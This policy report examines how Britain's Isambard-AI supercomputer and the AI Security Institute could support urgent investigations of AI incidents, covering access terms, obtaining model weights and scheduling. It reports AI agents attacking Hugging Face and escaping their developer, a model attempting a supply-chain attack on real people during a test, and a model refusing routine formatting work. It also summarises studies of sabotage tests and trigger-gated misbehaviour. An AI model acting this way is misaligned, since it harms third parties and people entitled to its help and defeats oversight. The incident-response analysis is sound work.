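If an investigator applied for time like any other user, the size of the award would not be the problem for a single model. Running a trillion-weight model on four Isambard-AI nodes uses 384 GPU hours a day, so a Gateway award would last 26 days, or 39 with the top-up. On a single Zenith node, the original award would last 52 days. Any of these periods is long enough to read a large set of logs or question an open-weight model thoroughly.

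Larger jobs would use up a Gateway award quickly. A five-trillion-weight model running on 20 nodes would do so in just over five days. Rerunning the Hugging Face attack with 1,200 agents might take 68 nodes, which would use up the award in a day and a half. Running it for a week would take about 46,000 GPU hours, more than twice the largest Rapid Access award and slightly less than the smallest AI Open Access award.

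Most of the victims who might want help could apply. UKRI's 2025 list of organisations eligible for Gateway included NHS bodies, charities and UK-registered companies of any size, so a hospital trust or a water company would qualify. It also included public research establishments, but not ordinary government departments. A minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, described eligibility more broadly in February 2026, when she told the House of Lords that the AIRR was free for "public sector organisations" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The difference doesn't affect AISI, which has its own track, but it might matter to the police or another department. Foreign investigators would have more trouble applying, because the UK government requires every project to take place in the UK and aim to benefit the country. An American organisation such as METR would probably need a British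 partner.

The subject of the work is not a serious obstacle either. Gateway is for research and development, and although its examples do not include incident response, they do include algorithms that resist attack and algorithms that can explain their decisions. A sympathetic reviewer could easily accept an investigation into why an agent misbehaved.

Applying through Gateway takes too long for a crisis. Somebody who applied on 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, would have reached the machine around 16 August, the last day of METR's visits to OpenAI, if everything had gone to plan. Hugging Face read its logs in hours. The larger calls would be no use because they open only occasionally, and an applicant to AI Open Access might have to review five proposals about quantum computing or fusion before getting an answer.

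The delay comes from the procedure, not the computers. UKRI and the department manage awards through a website called AIRRPortal. Alam (2025), one of Isambard-AI's builders, presented it as a single dashboard where the people who allocate time can set up projects on both AIRR sites. Alam's slides give the aim as "days to weeks" from idea to access. An official with the right login could presumably create an emergency project on the day it was needed, if someone had authorised them in advance.

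An organisation that won a Gateway award before a crisis could keep it ready for only three months, because the hours then expire and the start date can't move once UKRI has made the award. BriCS offers no general access for development and testing outside the official routes. A hospital trust that followed Hugging Face's advice and prepared a model in advance would need a new award every three months, and from the second award onwards it would have lower priority than first-time applicants. The three-month limit suits research because it stops people from hoarding time they aren't using, but a reserve requires someone to hold unused time.

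### What the access terms allow

Successful applicants would then have to accept the University of Bristol's *Access Terms*, a contract between the university and the user's organisation. The terms cover Isambard-AI and the neighbouring Isambard 3, but not Zenith. They were plainly written for academic research, and several clauses would work badly in an incident.

Users may work only on the project they have described to the university, which must be a UKRI award unless Bristol agrees otherwise in writing. The terms also forbid all commercial use, yet Sovereign AI gives time to start-ups, which suggests that Bristol already makes other arrangements for some users. Bristol could likewise allow incident work through a short written agreement with the government, signed before any emergency.

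Such an agreement would need to deal with publication, because Isambard-AI's terms require users to make all results freely available. An investigation might discover a reliable way to make a model attack hospitals, which nobody should publish before the developer has fixed the problem. Users can do government work on the machine up to the OFFICIAL level, the lowest of the UK's three security classifications. They can also use OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE material if they apply their own controls, but investigators could not use secret intelligence there.

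The clauses on data would matter most for a closed model. Users may not take data from a database without its owner's permission or break a duty of confidentiality, so they could not load weights that had leaked from a developer. They may send and receive data only at locations that Bristol or UKRI has approved, so one of them would have to approve the developer's site before a transfer began. Bristol is also allowed to share a project's details or material with UKRI, and a developer would probably want that term removed before it handed over a model worth billions.

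The terms prohibit "sending spam or malicious software" and any attempt to get round the machine's security or use resources assigned to others. They don't prohibit studying malicious code or a model that can write it. Running GLM-5.2 to read the logs of an attack would be fine. Rerunning the attack against a dummy target, on nodes assigned to the investigators, would probably be fine too, though Bristol would surely want to discuss it first.

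Liability would become a problem if an agent escaped. The user is responsible for everything that happens under the account, authorised or not, and must cover the university against claims from third parties. The university limits its own liability to £1,000 in most cases. An ordinary research team could hardly accept that risk for a model that had already broken into one company, so a government department would have to accept it.

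The University of Bristol's terms let it immediately halt any program where this is necessary to protect the machine, other users' work or the university's legitimate interests. It can also close the account of anyone whose use poses a security risk. These powers are a sensible safeguard for other users, but they also mean that Bristol could end a government investigation halfway through, unless the two sides had agreed beforehand what counts as too dangerous.

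The terms give government work no priority over other work, but they bind users to the access principles attached to UKRI's grant, so any priority in those principles would also apply. UKRI's guidance in the *AI open access call* is clearer. UKRI and BIST reserve the right to pause a user's access so that "high priority projects and urgent national requirements" can use the AIRR, and they promise as much notice as possible and help with rescheduling. An earlier version from UKRI gave the same right to DSIT, and Startup Mag reported a similar condition for the Innovator route.

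This is the crisis principle from the *UK Compute Roadmap* in a form that users have seen. It also fills one of the roadmap's gaps by naming the bodies that can act. An AI incident with national consequences would surely count as an "urgent national requirement", though UKRI doesn't define the phrase.

The clause could also cover a lot of computing time. If winners of the AI Open Access call use all 8 million hours, they will take up an average of about 17% of Isambard-AI over 12 months, or about a third over six months. Either share would be far more than the roughly 5% that a rerun with 1,200 agents might need. These estimates don't cover how quickly those users could be moved.

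The guidance for Gateway and Rapid Access contains no such clause, although UKRI's offer letters to successful applicants may include one. The start-ups on Sovereign AI's share get their time from a different body, under whatever terms it has agreed with them. If those terms don't allow a pause, these start-ups would be the hardest users to interrupt, and they are also adding the most new demand on Isambard-AI.

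## What the AI Security Institute already does with the machines

AISI has its own allocation on the AIRR, so it can skip the public access routes. In an emergency, government investigators could reach this computing power before any other, so its size and what AISI's staff can already do with it matter.

### From priority access to a dedicated share

UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* announced in 2023 that the Frontier AI Taskforce, AISI's predecessor, would have priority access to the AIRR. That November, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology carried the promise over to AISI in the institute's founding paper.

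Isambard-AI's engineers planned for AISI's use of the machine from the start. *Isambard IAM and Cybersecurity*, a slide deck by Williams and Alam from April 2024, listed the groups that would get time on it. AISI had its own entry, alongside the schemes run by the government and UKRI and the shares kept for the University of Bristol and its National Composites Centre, where the machine stands. According to the same slides, UKRI had discretion over how the machine was used and whose work came first, so AISI's priority still depended on UKRI's agreement. *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024), by the machine's designers, listed support for AISI's mission among the reasons Isambard-AI needed stricter access controls.

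According to Computer Weekly, AISI was also among the organisations that the AI minister, Jonathan Berry, expected to benefit when the first phase opened in 2024. That phase had only 168 chips.

The wording changed from priority to dedicated access in July 2025. In its compute roadmap, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology guaranteed AISI a dedicated track of computing time, and ministers told Parliament that AISI and the new Sovereign AI Unit would both have "dedicated access". A user with priority goes to the front of the queue and can use as much of the machine as the operator is willing to take from everyone else, while a user with a dedicated share gets a fixed amount and may have to stop when it runs out. A dedicated share is probably better for research, because staff can plan around it, but priority could be more useful in an emergency, when nobody knows in advance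 how much computing the work will need. AISI may well have both, since it still advertises priority access on its website.

Neither AISI nor the government appears to have published the percentage of the AIRR dedicated to AISI, or the number of GPU hours AISI has used. The closest available figure is on AISI's website, where it claims priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in the AIRR and the "exascale" programme, a separate plan for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. That is the cost of whole programmes, most of which AISI will never use. It is also five times the £300 million announced for the AIRR's first phase, so most of the money cannot have gone on the original machines in Bristol and Cambridge.

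Parliamentary answers don't fill the gap. According to Parallel Parliament, Narayan, the AI minister, answered two written questions in early 2026, one about plans for using Isambard and the other about the computing capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. Neither question was about AISI's part. In the second answer, he repeated the government's plan to expand the AIRR twentyfold by 2030. AISI's allocation would grow with the AIRR if it is a percentage, but not if it is a fixed number of hours.

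The missing figure for AISI's share matters to an emergency plan. One per cent of Isambard-AI is about 13 nodes, enough to run a trillion-weight incident model on four nodes and a second model of the same size to read the logs, with a few nodes to spare. AISI would need other users' nodes for anything much larger. Five per cent is 68 nodes, which might be enough to rerun the Hugging Face attack with 1,200 agents or to fine-tune a trillion-weight model in full. With that share, AISI could start most of the work described so far without moving any other user.

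These percentages are averages, and AISI's researchers may be using all of its nodes when an incident happens. But AISI could presumably stop their experiments without asking another department, so its share is the easiest part of the machine to free up.

### Research on open-weight models

The clearest published example of how AISI has used its time on the machines is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an AISI-led study that acknowledges the use of Isambard-AI. Five of its ten authors worked at AISI. In the study, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models, which tried to change the person's mind about one of 707 political issues.

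The researchers tested whether a model's persuasiveness depends more on its size or on how it is trained and instructed. A model trained with ten times as much computing moved opinions by about 1.6 percentage points more. Extra training for persuasion could have a larger effect. In the most successful method, the model wrote at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, as much as one version of OpenAI's far larger GPT-4o. Methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

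The engineering behind these results is the useful part for an emergency. The largest open-weight model the team fine-tuned, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion weights. Stored at 16 bits each, they take 810 GB, so the model needs three Isambard-AI nodes just to run. Fine-tuning all the weights at the usual 16 bytes each would take at least 17 nodes, although the team may have used a method that needs less memory. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025, before the full machine opened that July, so the work on Isambard-AI probably used the 42-node first phase or early test access to the second.

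But Isambard-AI could have done only part of the work. Several of the 19 models were closed and ran on their developers' computers. The model that picked the most persuasive replies was a version of GPT-4o, which the team trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. So even the open-weight models in this part of the study depended on OpenAI, a company outside the government's control. An investigation of an OpenAI model would have to avoid that dependence.

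AISI also gives outside researchers time on Isambard-AI. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) credits AISI with granting access. Five of the paper's seven authors are from Geodesic Research, an AI safety group, and one is from AISI. This fits the roadmap's promise that AISI would allocate its own track, and it means AISI can bring outsiders onto the machine without a public call.

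O'Brien and colleagues trained models to misbehave, then tested whether they could confine the bad behaviour to a special mode. They first trained an open-weight Nvidia model with 120 billion parameters on 300 million tokens of invented documents. In these documents, AI systems behave badly in a mode marked by a made-up word and behave well everywhere else. The researchers then taught the model, in this mode, to give dangerous financial, medical and sporting advice, and tested it outside the mode.

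The model gave bad advice on 49% of questions like those it had been trained on without the invented documents, and on 21% with them. On broader tests of harmful behaviour, the rate fell from 41% to 17%. Telling the model that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the made-up word, still brought back much of the bad behaviour. A simpler method, in which the training instructions openly ask for bad advice, did better on the narrow test and about as well on the broad ones. The team also tried versions of the model with 30 billion and 550 billion weights and got weaker results.

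An investigator with the weights of an incident model would do much the same work, changing the model's training and counting how often a behaviour appears. Training every weight of the 550-billion-weight model takes about 8.8 TB of memory, or at least 23 Isambard-AI nodes. If the team trained it that way in Bristol, people who work with AISI have already done a job more than half as large as fine-tuning a trillion-weight model.

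A related study, *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), also came from Geodesic Research and had a co-author from AISI. Its acknowledgements credit the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access to Isambard but don't mention AISI's share, so the computing time may have come from another allocation. The team trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on text that differed in how it portrayed AI systems. Adding many documents about well-behaved AI reduced the share of test questions on which a model chose a harmful action from 45% to 9%.

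These studies also allow a rough estimate of how much computing such work takes. *Alignment Pretraining* used about a quarter as many tokens as Meta's Llama 2, or some 500 billion. At six operations per weight per token, and with the chips at 35% of their rated speed, training one model would take around 17,000 GPU hours. The four main versions would take about 66,000, or half a day of the whole of Isambard-AI. (The team also thanks other providers of computing, so some of this may have happened elsewhere.)

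Fine-tuning takes much less compute. The 120-billion-weight model that O'Brien and colleagues used activates only about 12 billion weights for each token. Even at a tenth of the chips' rated speed, training on the invented documents and the general training that followed would take under 200 GPU hours per model. The team also trained many versions and ran other experiments, which could multiply the total many times over, but it would still be small for the machine. The published work would therefore easily fit in a very small share of Isambard-AI. Either AISI's allocation is modest or most of what it does there is unpublished, and the studies don't show which.

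### Work that runs elsewhere

Much of AISI's best-known work involves closed models, and it needs hardly any computing power of AISI's own because testers send text to the developer's computers and read the replies. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), AISI staff tested whether four closed models would sabotage safety research if they worked as assistants inside an AI company. Three were Anthropic's and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5. One of the Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also helped run the tests by playing the human colleague and supplying fake results from the computer tools. The team found no sabotage.

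At least one secondary account links this study to Isambard-AI, but the paper never mentions the machine. The work would not have needed it, because all four models were closed, including the one that also ran the tests.

The study also shows some drawbacks of working this way. AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of GPT-5. For one comparison, it had to replace the preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 with the released version because the preview was no longer available. The models also sometimes refused to help with AISI's research. Sonnet 4.5 once would not tidy the formatting of the test descriptions because the research involved deception. These problems were minor in a planned study, but in an urgent investigation they would be a good reason to have an open-weight model on a government machine. Hugging Face learned the value of an open-weight model when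 commercial models refused to read its logs.

AISI's third kind of work is testing AI agents, especially their ability to hack. Its free testing software, Inspect, can set up sealed environments for these tests on the kinds of server clusters that cloud companies rent out. Isambard-AI is a poor fit for this because it uses Arm processors, so the tests probably run in a commercial cloud. None is publicly known to have run on Isambard-AI.

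In July 2026, during one of AISI's cyber tests, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people will install. It targeted real people who had no part in the test. AISI investigated by putting a range of models into recreations of the incident, and built a fully simulated test to find out whether other models behave the same way (UK AISI, 2026).

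This is the closest AISI has come in public to the kind of investigation a crisis reserve would support. AISI had run the test itself, which gave it an advantage over METR, which had spent weeks getting complete records from OpenAI. But Mythos 5 is a closed model, so researchers can study its behaviour without its weights or a supercomputer. The investigation is also weak evidence of how quickly AISI can work. The incident's reference number is dated 28 July and the report appeared in November, although AISI had disclosed the incident earlier and was also tightening its security in the meantime.

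AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on keeping AI systems under control, offered grants of up to £1 million, plus up to £5 million in Amazon cloud credits, according to the UK government. Cloud credits suit a fund with partners abroad, because the AIRR's public routes require projects to take place in the UK. AISI also gives some outside researchers time on Isambard-AI, as the Geodesic study shows, but there is no published list of them.

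### What this experience is worth in an emergency

AISI's regular use of Isambard-AI would remove several delays, the first of which is in getting people onto the machine. Under the system Williams and Alam describe, each project has a leader, an amount of computing, start and end dates and a list of users. The leader invites a colleague, who registers with a login from their own institution, and the leader confirms that it is the right person. If AISI's projects work like this, an AISI researcher could probably add an investigator within hours, whereas a newcomer applying through the Gateway route would wait about a month.

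Working software would save more time. These studies have already dealt with Arm processors and with models too large for a single node. This experience would help most with job (a), running an open-weight incident model. It would help less with an unfamiliar closed model, because the 550-billion-weight model came from Nvidia, which also makes the chips and much of the software for training on them. Research software is also a poor guide to how quickly AISI could serve a model to hundreds of agents at once.

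Some of the people with this experience don't work for AISI. The Geodesic researchers probably did much of the hands-on training in their studies, and an emergency plan that relied on them would have to name them, with security checks done in advance. The persuasion study had more AISI authors, but its experiments ended in May 2025, and staff may have moved on since.

AISI must also have some agreement that lets it use the machine, so lawyers would not have to draft a completely new one. It is less certain how well that agreement would hold up. The science department guaranteed AISI's track before the government split the department up, and neither the Cabinet Office nor the business department seems to have said publicly whether the guarantee survived. This would be worth checking before an incident.

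No published study has tested the harder parts of an emergency. All the models that AISI and its partners are known to have run on Isambard-AI were open-weight, so anyone who stole the files would have gained nothing they couldn't already download. A developer deciding whether to send its most valuable model to Bristol would therefore learn little from this record.

There is also no public sign that AISI has ever taken nodes from other users at short notice. The persuasion experiments lasted five months, and research of this kind can usually wait a few days in the queue, or until Monday if something fails on a Friday night. An investigation of agents that are still attacking hospitals could not wait, so it would need engineers from both AISI and Bristol on call day and night. AISI could test how close it is to having that cover with an unannounced weekend drill on its own share. Running a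 trillion-weight open-weight model for two days would use only 768 GPU hours.

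## Obtaining the model involved in an incident

As far as the public record shows, AISI has run only open-weight models on Isambard-AI. If a closed model caused an incident, investigators would first have to get it from its developer, and they have no power under British law to compel the developer to hand it over.

Investigators might not know at first which kind of model to look for. In late November 2026, somebody attacked the computers of the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the UK's benefits and state pensions. The speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools had enabled it, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). But an attack's speed doesn't show which model was used. In July, Hugging Face went about a week without knowing whether an open or a closed model had attacked it. AI-assisted attacks are becoming common.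 The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of such attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026).

An investigator can easily get the weights of an open-weight model, but only the attacker has a full record of what the model did. The developer of a closed model usually has detailed records but keeps the weights to itself.

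### Open-weight models

The government can download an open-weight model without anyone's consent. It would do best to download the leading ones before an incident, because most of them are on Hugging Face's website, and Hugging Face was the victim of the July incident. Ten models of a terabyte each would take up 0.05% of Isambard-AI's main store. A developer that later takes a model off the website can't recall copies already downloaded.

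AISI found in 2026 that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking, which gives a rough idea of how often the model involved in an incident would be open. Suppose a developer releases a closed model in January that is the first able to carry out some new kind of attack. If such an attack happens in March, the attacker almost certainly used a closed model. By August, the attacker could have used an open one. So closed models, which are harder for investigators to get, will probably be involved in the first incidents of each new kind, when investigators know least about the danger.

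The finding covers only hacking and compares open models with closed models already on sale. The research model that powered most of July's agents had never been released, so open models were presumably more than seven months behind it.

If a developer refused to share its model, investigators could test an open-weight model of similar ability instead. They could learn whether a model that capable can carry out the attack and which defences stop it, but not why the model in the incident attacked, because two models with the same test scores can react quite differently to an impossible task.

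Even when the incident model is open, the publicly available version may not be the one the attacker used, because the attacker may have fine-tuned it to remove its safeguards. With low-rank adaptation, the changes fit in a small file that may exist only on the attacker's computer. Investigators could fine-tune their own copy to imitate the result, but it might behave differently from the attacker's model.

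Government analysts would also lack the attacker's prompts and tools. The same weights can power a harmless coding assistant or an agent that breaks into servers, depending on the instructions and the software around them. The victim's logs show the commands that reached its servers, but not the failed attempts elsewhere or the model's reasoning. METR relied mostly on messages and transcripts held by OpenAI to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. If a criminal had run an open-weight model privately, only the criminal would have had those records.

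The police would therefore have to seize the attacker's computer or get the records from the company that rented out the chips. This is ordinary detective work if the suspect is in Britain, but it may take months if the suspect is abroad. Rented servers are often wiped when the rental ends, so quickly asking the company to preserve the data could matter more than any amount of computing power in Bristol.

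### What developers have promised

AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Only legislation could give it that power.

In 2023, leading developers promised the UK government early or priority access to their models for safety research and to help it build better tests. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The commitments mention weights only as something to protect from theft. The companies also promised to share sensitive information with trusted bodies, including their home governments, but for OpenAI and Anthropic that means the US government.

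Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each signed a non-binding memorandum with the UK government in 2025. The memoranda cover research, testing and information sharing, and none seems to provide for handing over model weights. The detailed terms on which AISI tests a particular model are mostly private.

In practice, access usually means permission to query a model over a network, often before its release. This would help with job (c), reading the logs and trying to reproduce what happened, because investigators could test the same model in a recreation of the incident. But they need the weights for job (b), running a closed model on a government machine.

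The promises about incidents are even weaker. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that a company will disclose an incident, according to *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report on AI safety by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, had already written to the AI minister after the Hugging Face attack to ask what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

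The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will require operators of essential services, data centres and IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This duty falls mostly on victims. In July the victim was the first to know, so such a rule would have given officials an early warning, but it would not have identified the model responsible.

A UK-US agreement that took effect in 2022 lets British police order an American company to hand over data about a user in a serious criminal case without going through an American court. This would probably cover a hacker's conversations with a chatbot, but it wouldn't cover the model's weights, because the company doesn't hold those on a user's behalf. The agreement might not have helped with the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI was running the agents itself.

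### Why a developer might refuse, or agree

The obvious reason for a developer to refuse to share a model's weights is the risk of theft. Keeping a copy in Bristol would create a second place to steal them from, so the developer would want to see strong protection first. It would also worry about trade secrets. The weights reveal a model's size and much of its design, and the private software needed to run them well could be almost as useful to a competitor. Its lawyers would also object because the investigation might produce evidence for people suing the company, and the logs could contain other customers' private data.

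A developer would also have reasons to cooperate. If a victim doesn't know which model attacked it, every innocent company has an interest in showing that its model wasn't responsible. People are more likely to believe an outside investigation than the company's own account, which may be why OpenAI gave METR access. AISI has also been useful to developers, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. A company that refused to help during a national emergency would also strengthen the case for a law compelling it to.

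But these are mostly reasons for a developer to let investigators work on its own computers rather than to hand over the weights. The developer then gets the credibility of an outside inquiry while keeping its model and some control over the findings. During Burnham's evidence, Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the committee behind *Guardrails for growth*, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator had published about it. Unless the law compels it to hand over the weights, a large American developer will most likely keep them in America, and the AIRR will at most help investigators read the logs.

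Closed models from smaller British developers might be easier to obtain. According to Olson (2026), in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?*, the start-up Cosine is training a language model on Isambard-AI and plans to offer it to banks, phone companies and weapons manufacturers early in 2027. If that model went wrong inside a bank, a copy might already be in Bristol, where Isambard-AI is housed. British courts would have jurisdiction over the company, and its software would already work on the machine. Cosine would still have to agree, but this is by far the easiest case of a closed model.

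### The American government can also say no

A willing developer may not be allowed to help. In June 2026 the White House briefly barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's advanced models. The order came three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a powerful model for general use, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier* by RUSI, a British defence think tank. RUSI reports that the reasons were a disagreement over a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that adversaries might exploit, and concern about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to American national security. The quoted phrase comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which suggests that the government treated the models as a controlled export.

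During this short episode, everyone who relied on those models over a network lost access, though they had done nothing wrong. If AISI's emergency plan had used one of them to read logs, the plan would have stopped working that day. An open-weight model already stored in Bristol would have kept running, which is another reason to use one for job (c), besides the safety filters that hindered Hugging Face.

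The implications are worse for job (b), because a government that won't let foreigners query a model is unlikely to let them have its weights. It can cut off network access later, but it can't take back a file. Sending investigators to San Francisco might not help either, since US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

American policy on weights has been more favourable to Britain in the past. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, with a broad exemption for close allies, including the UK. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, before companies had to comply. The two governments could still agree to a similar exemption for emergencies, preferably before an attack rather than during one.

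Washington interfered again in September, this time with AISI itself. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. The request went beyond a June presidential order. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*, that order asks participating developers to give the American government certain powerful models for up to 30 days before release.

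AISI got its access back after 17 days. A delay that long is a nuisance in ordinary testing, but during an incident it could last the whole emergency. OpenAI told the public about its agents' escape 13 days after it happened.

Both restrictions ended quickly, and an American government might well be more willing to allow access if the same model were attacking American hospitals too. But the choice would be that government's, and even a developer that had signed a contract with AISI could not promise to ignore its orders.

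### What the government has proposed

Ministers began to plan for AI incidents in the autumn of 2026. On 23 September, Narayan, the AI minister, wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced the first steps towards a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. Narayan told Parliament that when an agent causes serious harm, the government must be able to find out quickly what went wrong, contain the danger and help the victims.

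This is very close to what a crisis reserve is for, but the statement doesn't mention computing or how the team would get hold of a model. Narayan named three organisations working on the plans: AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the culture department. The list doesn't include BIST or UKRI, which together control the AIRR.

The strongest proposal is the amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that the government tabled on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment's aim as understanding how AI cyber incidents happen and preventing repeats, with detailed regulations to follow after consultation. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes much broader powers, under which ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, order them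 to test their own models and punish those that refuse. If an energy company used a model, the model's developer could come under the law as a critical supplier.

Smith was arguing against the amendment and so had reason to interpret it as broadly as possible. If that interpretation is right, the amendment comes closer to compulsory access than any other proposal, and it would apply to incidents at the kind of organisation most likely to need the government's help. But the power to inspect a model may not include the power to take a copy. The bill had not become law by the end of November.

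Byrne's committee published *Guardrails for growth* on 18 November, after questioning OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they work with AISI. It found ten gaps in the UK's arrangements. The second is the lack of legal powers over access to models, so the committee evidently didn't think the amendment had settled that. The sixth is the lack of compulsory incident reporting, and the seventh is the lack of a power to stop a model's use. None of the ten is specifically about investigating an incident afterwards. The committee also suggested a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, which would give them more reason to help investigators, or at least to show that they had been careful.

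On 29 November, AISI's directors warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. The directors were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. If they are right, serious incidents will become more likely. But the passages that Burnham read to MPs the next day contain warnings but no request for new powers.

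Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons committees, and wrote to it about AI the same day. He offered four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety while Britain chairs the group in 2027.

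The second and third principles would help an investigator. Burnham suggested that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies, where they could see an incident's records at once and wouldn't need the weights to be in Bristol. For now, though, the Prime Minister's Office says the government is only asking companies to be transparent and offering AISI's help with testing. It also announced a new cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham, which would be a natural place to settle a dispute between the department that runs AISI and the one that controls the AIRR.

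A week later, on 6 December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British law requiring independent testing of advanced AI models before release, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had said the day before that such testing should be a standard part of developing advanced AI, including open-weight models. Reynolds's position doesn't necessarily contradict the amendment, which seems to be about models that essential services depend on rather than all advanced models. Still, it is hard to imagine the same government ordering an American company to send its model weights to Bristol.

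### Whether to make access compulsory

Reynolds argues that most frontier AI comes from the United States and China, so a British law can do little to restrain it and might lead companies to keep their products out of Britain. Relatedly, Smith argues that Britain needs American models to find and fix weaknesses in its own software. As evidence that regulation has drawbacks, Smith cites GovAI's finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU.

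Those figures seem to slightly support compulsion, if anything. The EU's AI Act already allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and companies still release most models there on time. The gap between the EU and the UK is only four percentage points, and other European laws may explain part of it. But the Commission's powers are very new, so any real harm to releases may not have appeared yet.

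A power to obtain a model only after an incident would probably burden developers less than compulsory testing, because it wouldn't delay any release and a company might never be subject to it. It would also apply when developers are least likely to cooperate voluntarily, since those with the most to hide have the most reason to refuse.

Two other objections are stronger. First, Britain can't physically enforce an order for a file held in America, and the American government could forbid the company to obey. Britain's main threat would be to ban the product, which would also punish its British users. Second, the weights are of little use in a hurry without the developer's engineers, whose help a court can't guarantee even if it can order the company to hand over the file.

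Metreweli compared AI testing with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Aviation also has an international convention on investigating accidents, under which the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it has a right to take part and a duty to supply information. A Manchester Compact could copy this. The country that suffered an AI incident would lead, the developer's country would take part, and the rules for sharing the model would be agreed in advance. This would need American agreement, which the events of June and September suggest would be hard to get.

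A narrower British law could give investigators much of what they need without any transfer of weights. It could require a developer to preserve an incident model and to hand over the complete transcripts within a few days. Incomplete transcripts held up METR, and nothing in British law would have stopped OpenAI from deleting its research model instead of encrypting it. Transcripts are also much less valuable to steal than weights, so a company would have less reason to fight the order. Its American lawyers might still object, but investigators could start reading the transcripts on Isambard-AI as soon as they arrived.

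## Clearing capacity for an urgent job

Once investigators have transcripts or a model to work on, they need nodes on Isambard-AI, which may already be full of other people's jobs. Getting four nodes could take a few minutes or most of a day, depending on whether any four will do and whether the operator is willing to stop running jobs.

### How the scheduler shares out the nodes

Isambard-AI's users must submit each program as a job to Slurm, the scheduler, with the number of chips it needs and a time limit. Slurm starts the job when enough chips are free.

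No ordinary job can run for more than 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. Longer jobs would hold up everyone else, and the engineers need regular chances to install security patches. Someone who wants to train a model for a week submits a chain of jobs, each of which saves its progress before its time runs out so the next can continue. Because of this limit, if Slurm stopped starting new jobs in an emergency, the whole machine would be empty within a day.

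Only 38 of the 42 nodes in the machine's first phase are available for general work. BriCS keeps two for its administrators, and the other two are probably login nodes. Each project on the first phase is also limited to 32 GPUs, or eight nodes. The first phase is therefore less convenient as a ready-made reserve than it looks, and a job that needs 42 nodes has to run on the second phase, where all 1,320 nodes are available for general work.

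The second phase has a small pool of nodes for short, urgent tasks such as fixing a broken program. A job in this pool can use up to four nodes for up to eight hours, at a 50% higher charge. A trillion-weight model needs four nodes, so an AISI researcher with an existing project could run one there without asking anyone, if the pool had room. But BriCS forbids large volumes of routine work in the pool and lets each user run only one job at a time, so it would suit the first evening of an investigation better than the following week.

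### Waiting for nodes

The least disruptive way to get more nodes is to put the urgent job at the front of the queue. Running jobs would continue, and the urgent job would take each node as it became free. BriCS would have to make an exception, because its *Frequently Asked Questions* says the queue treats all users equally.

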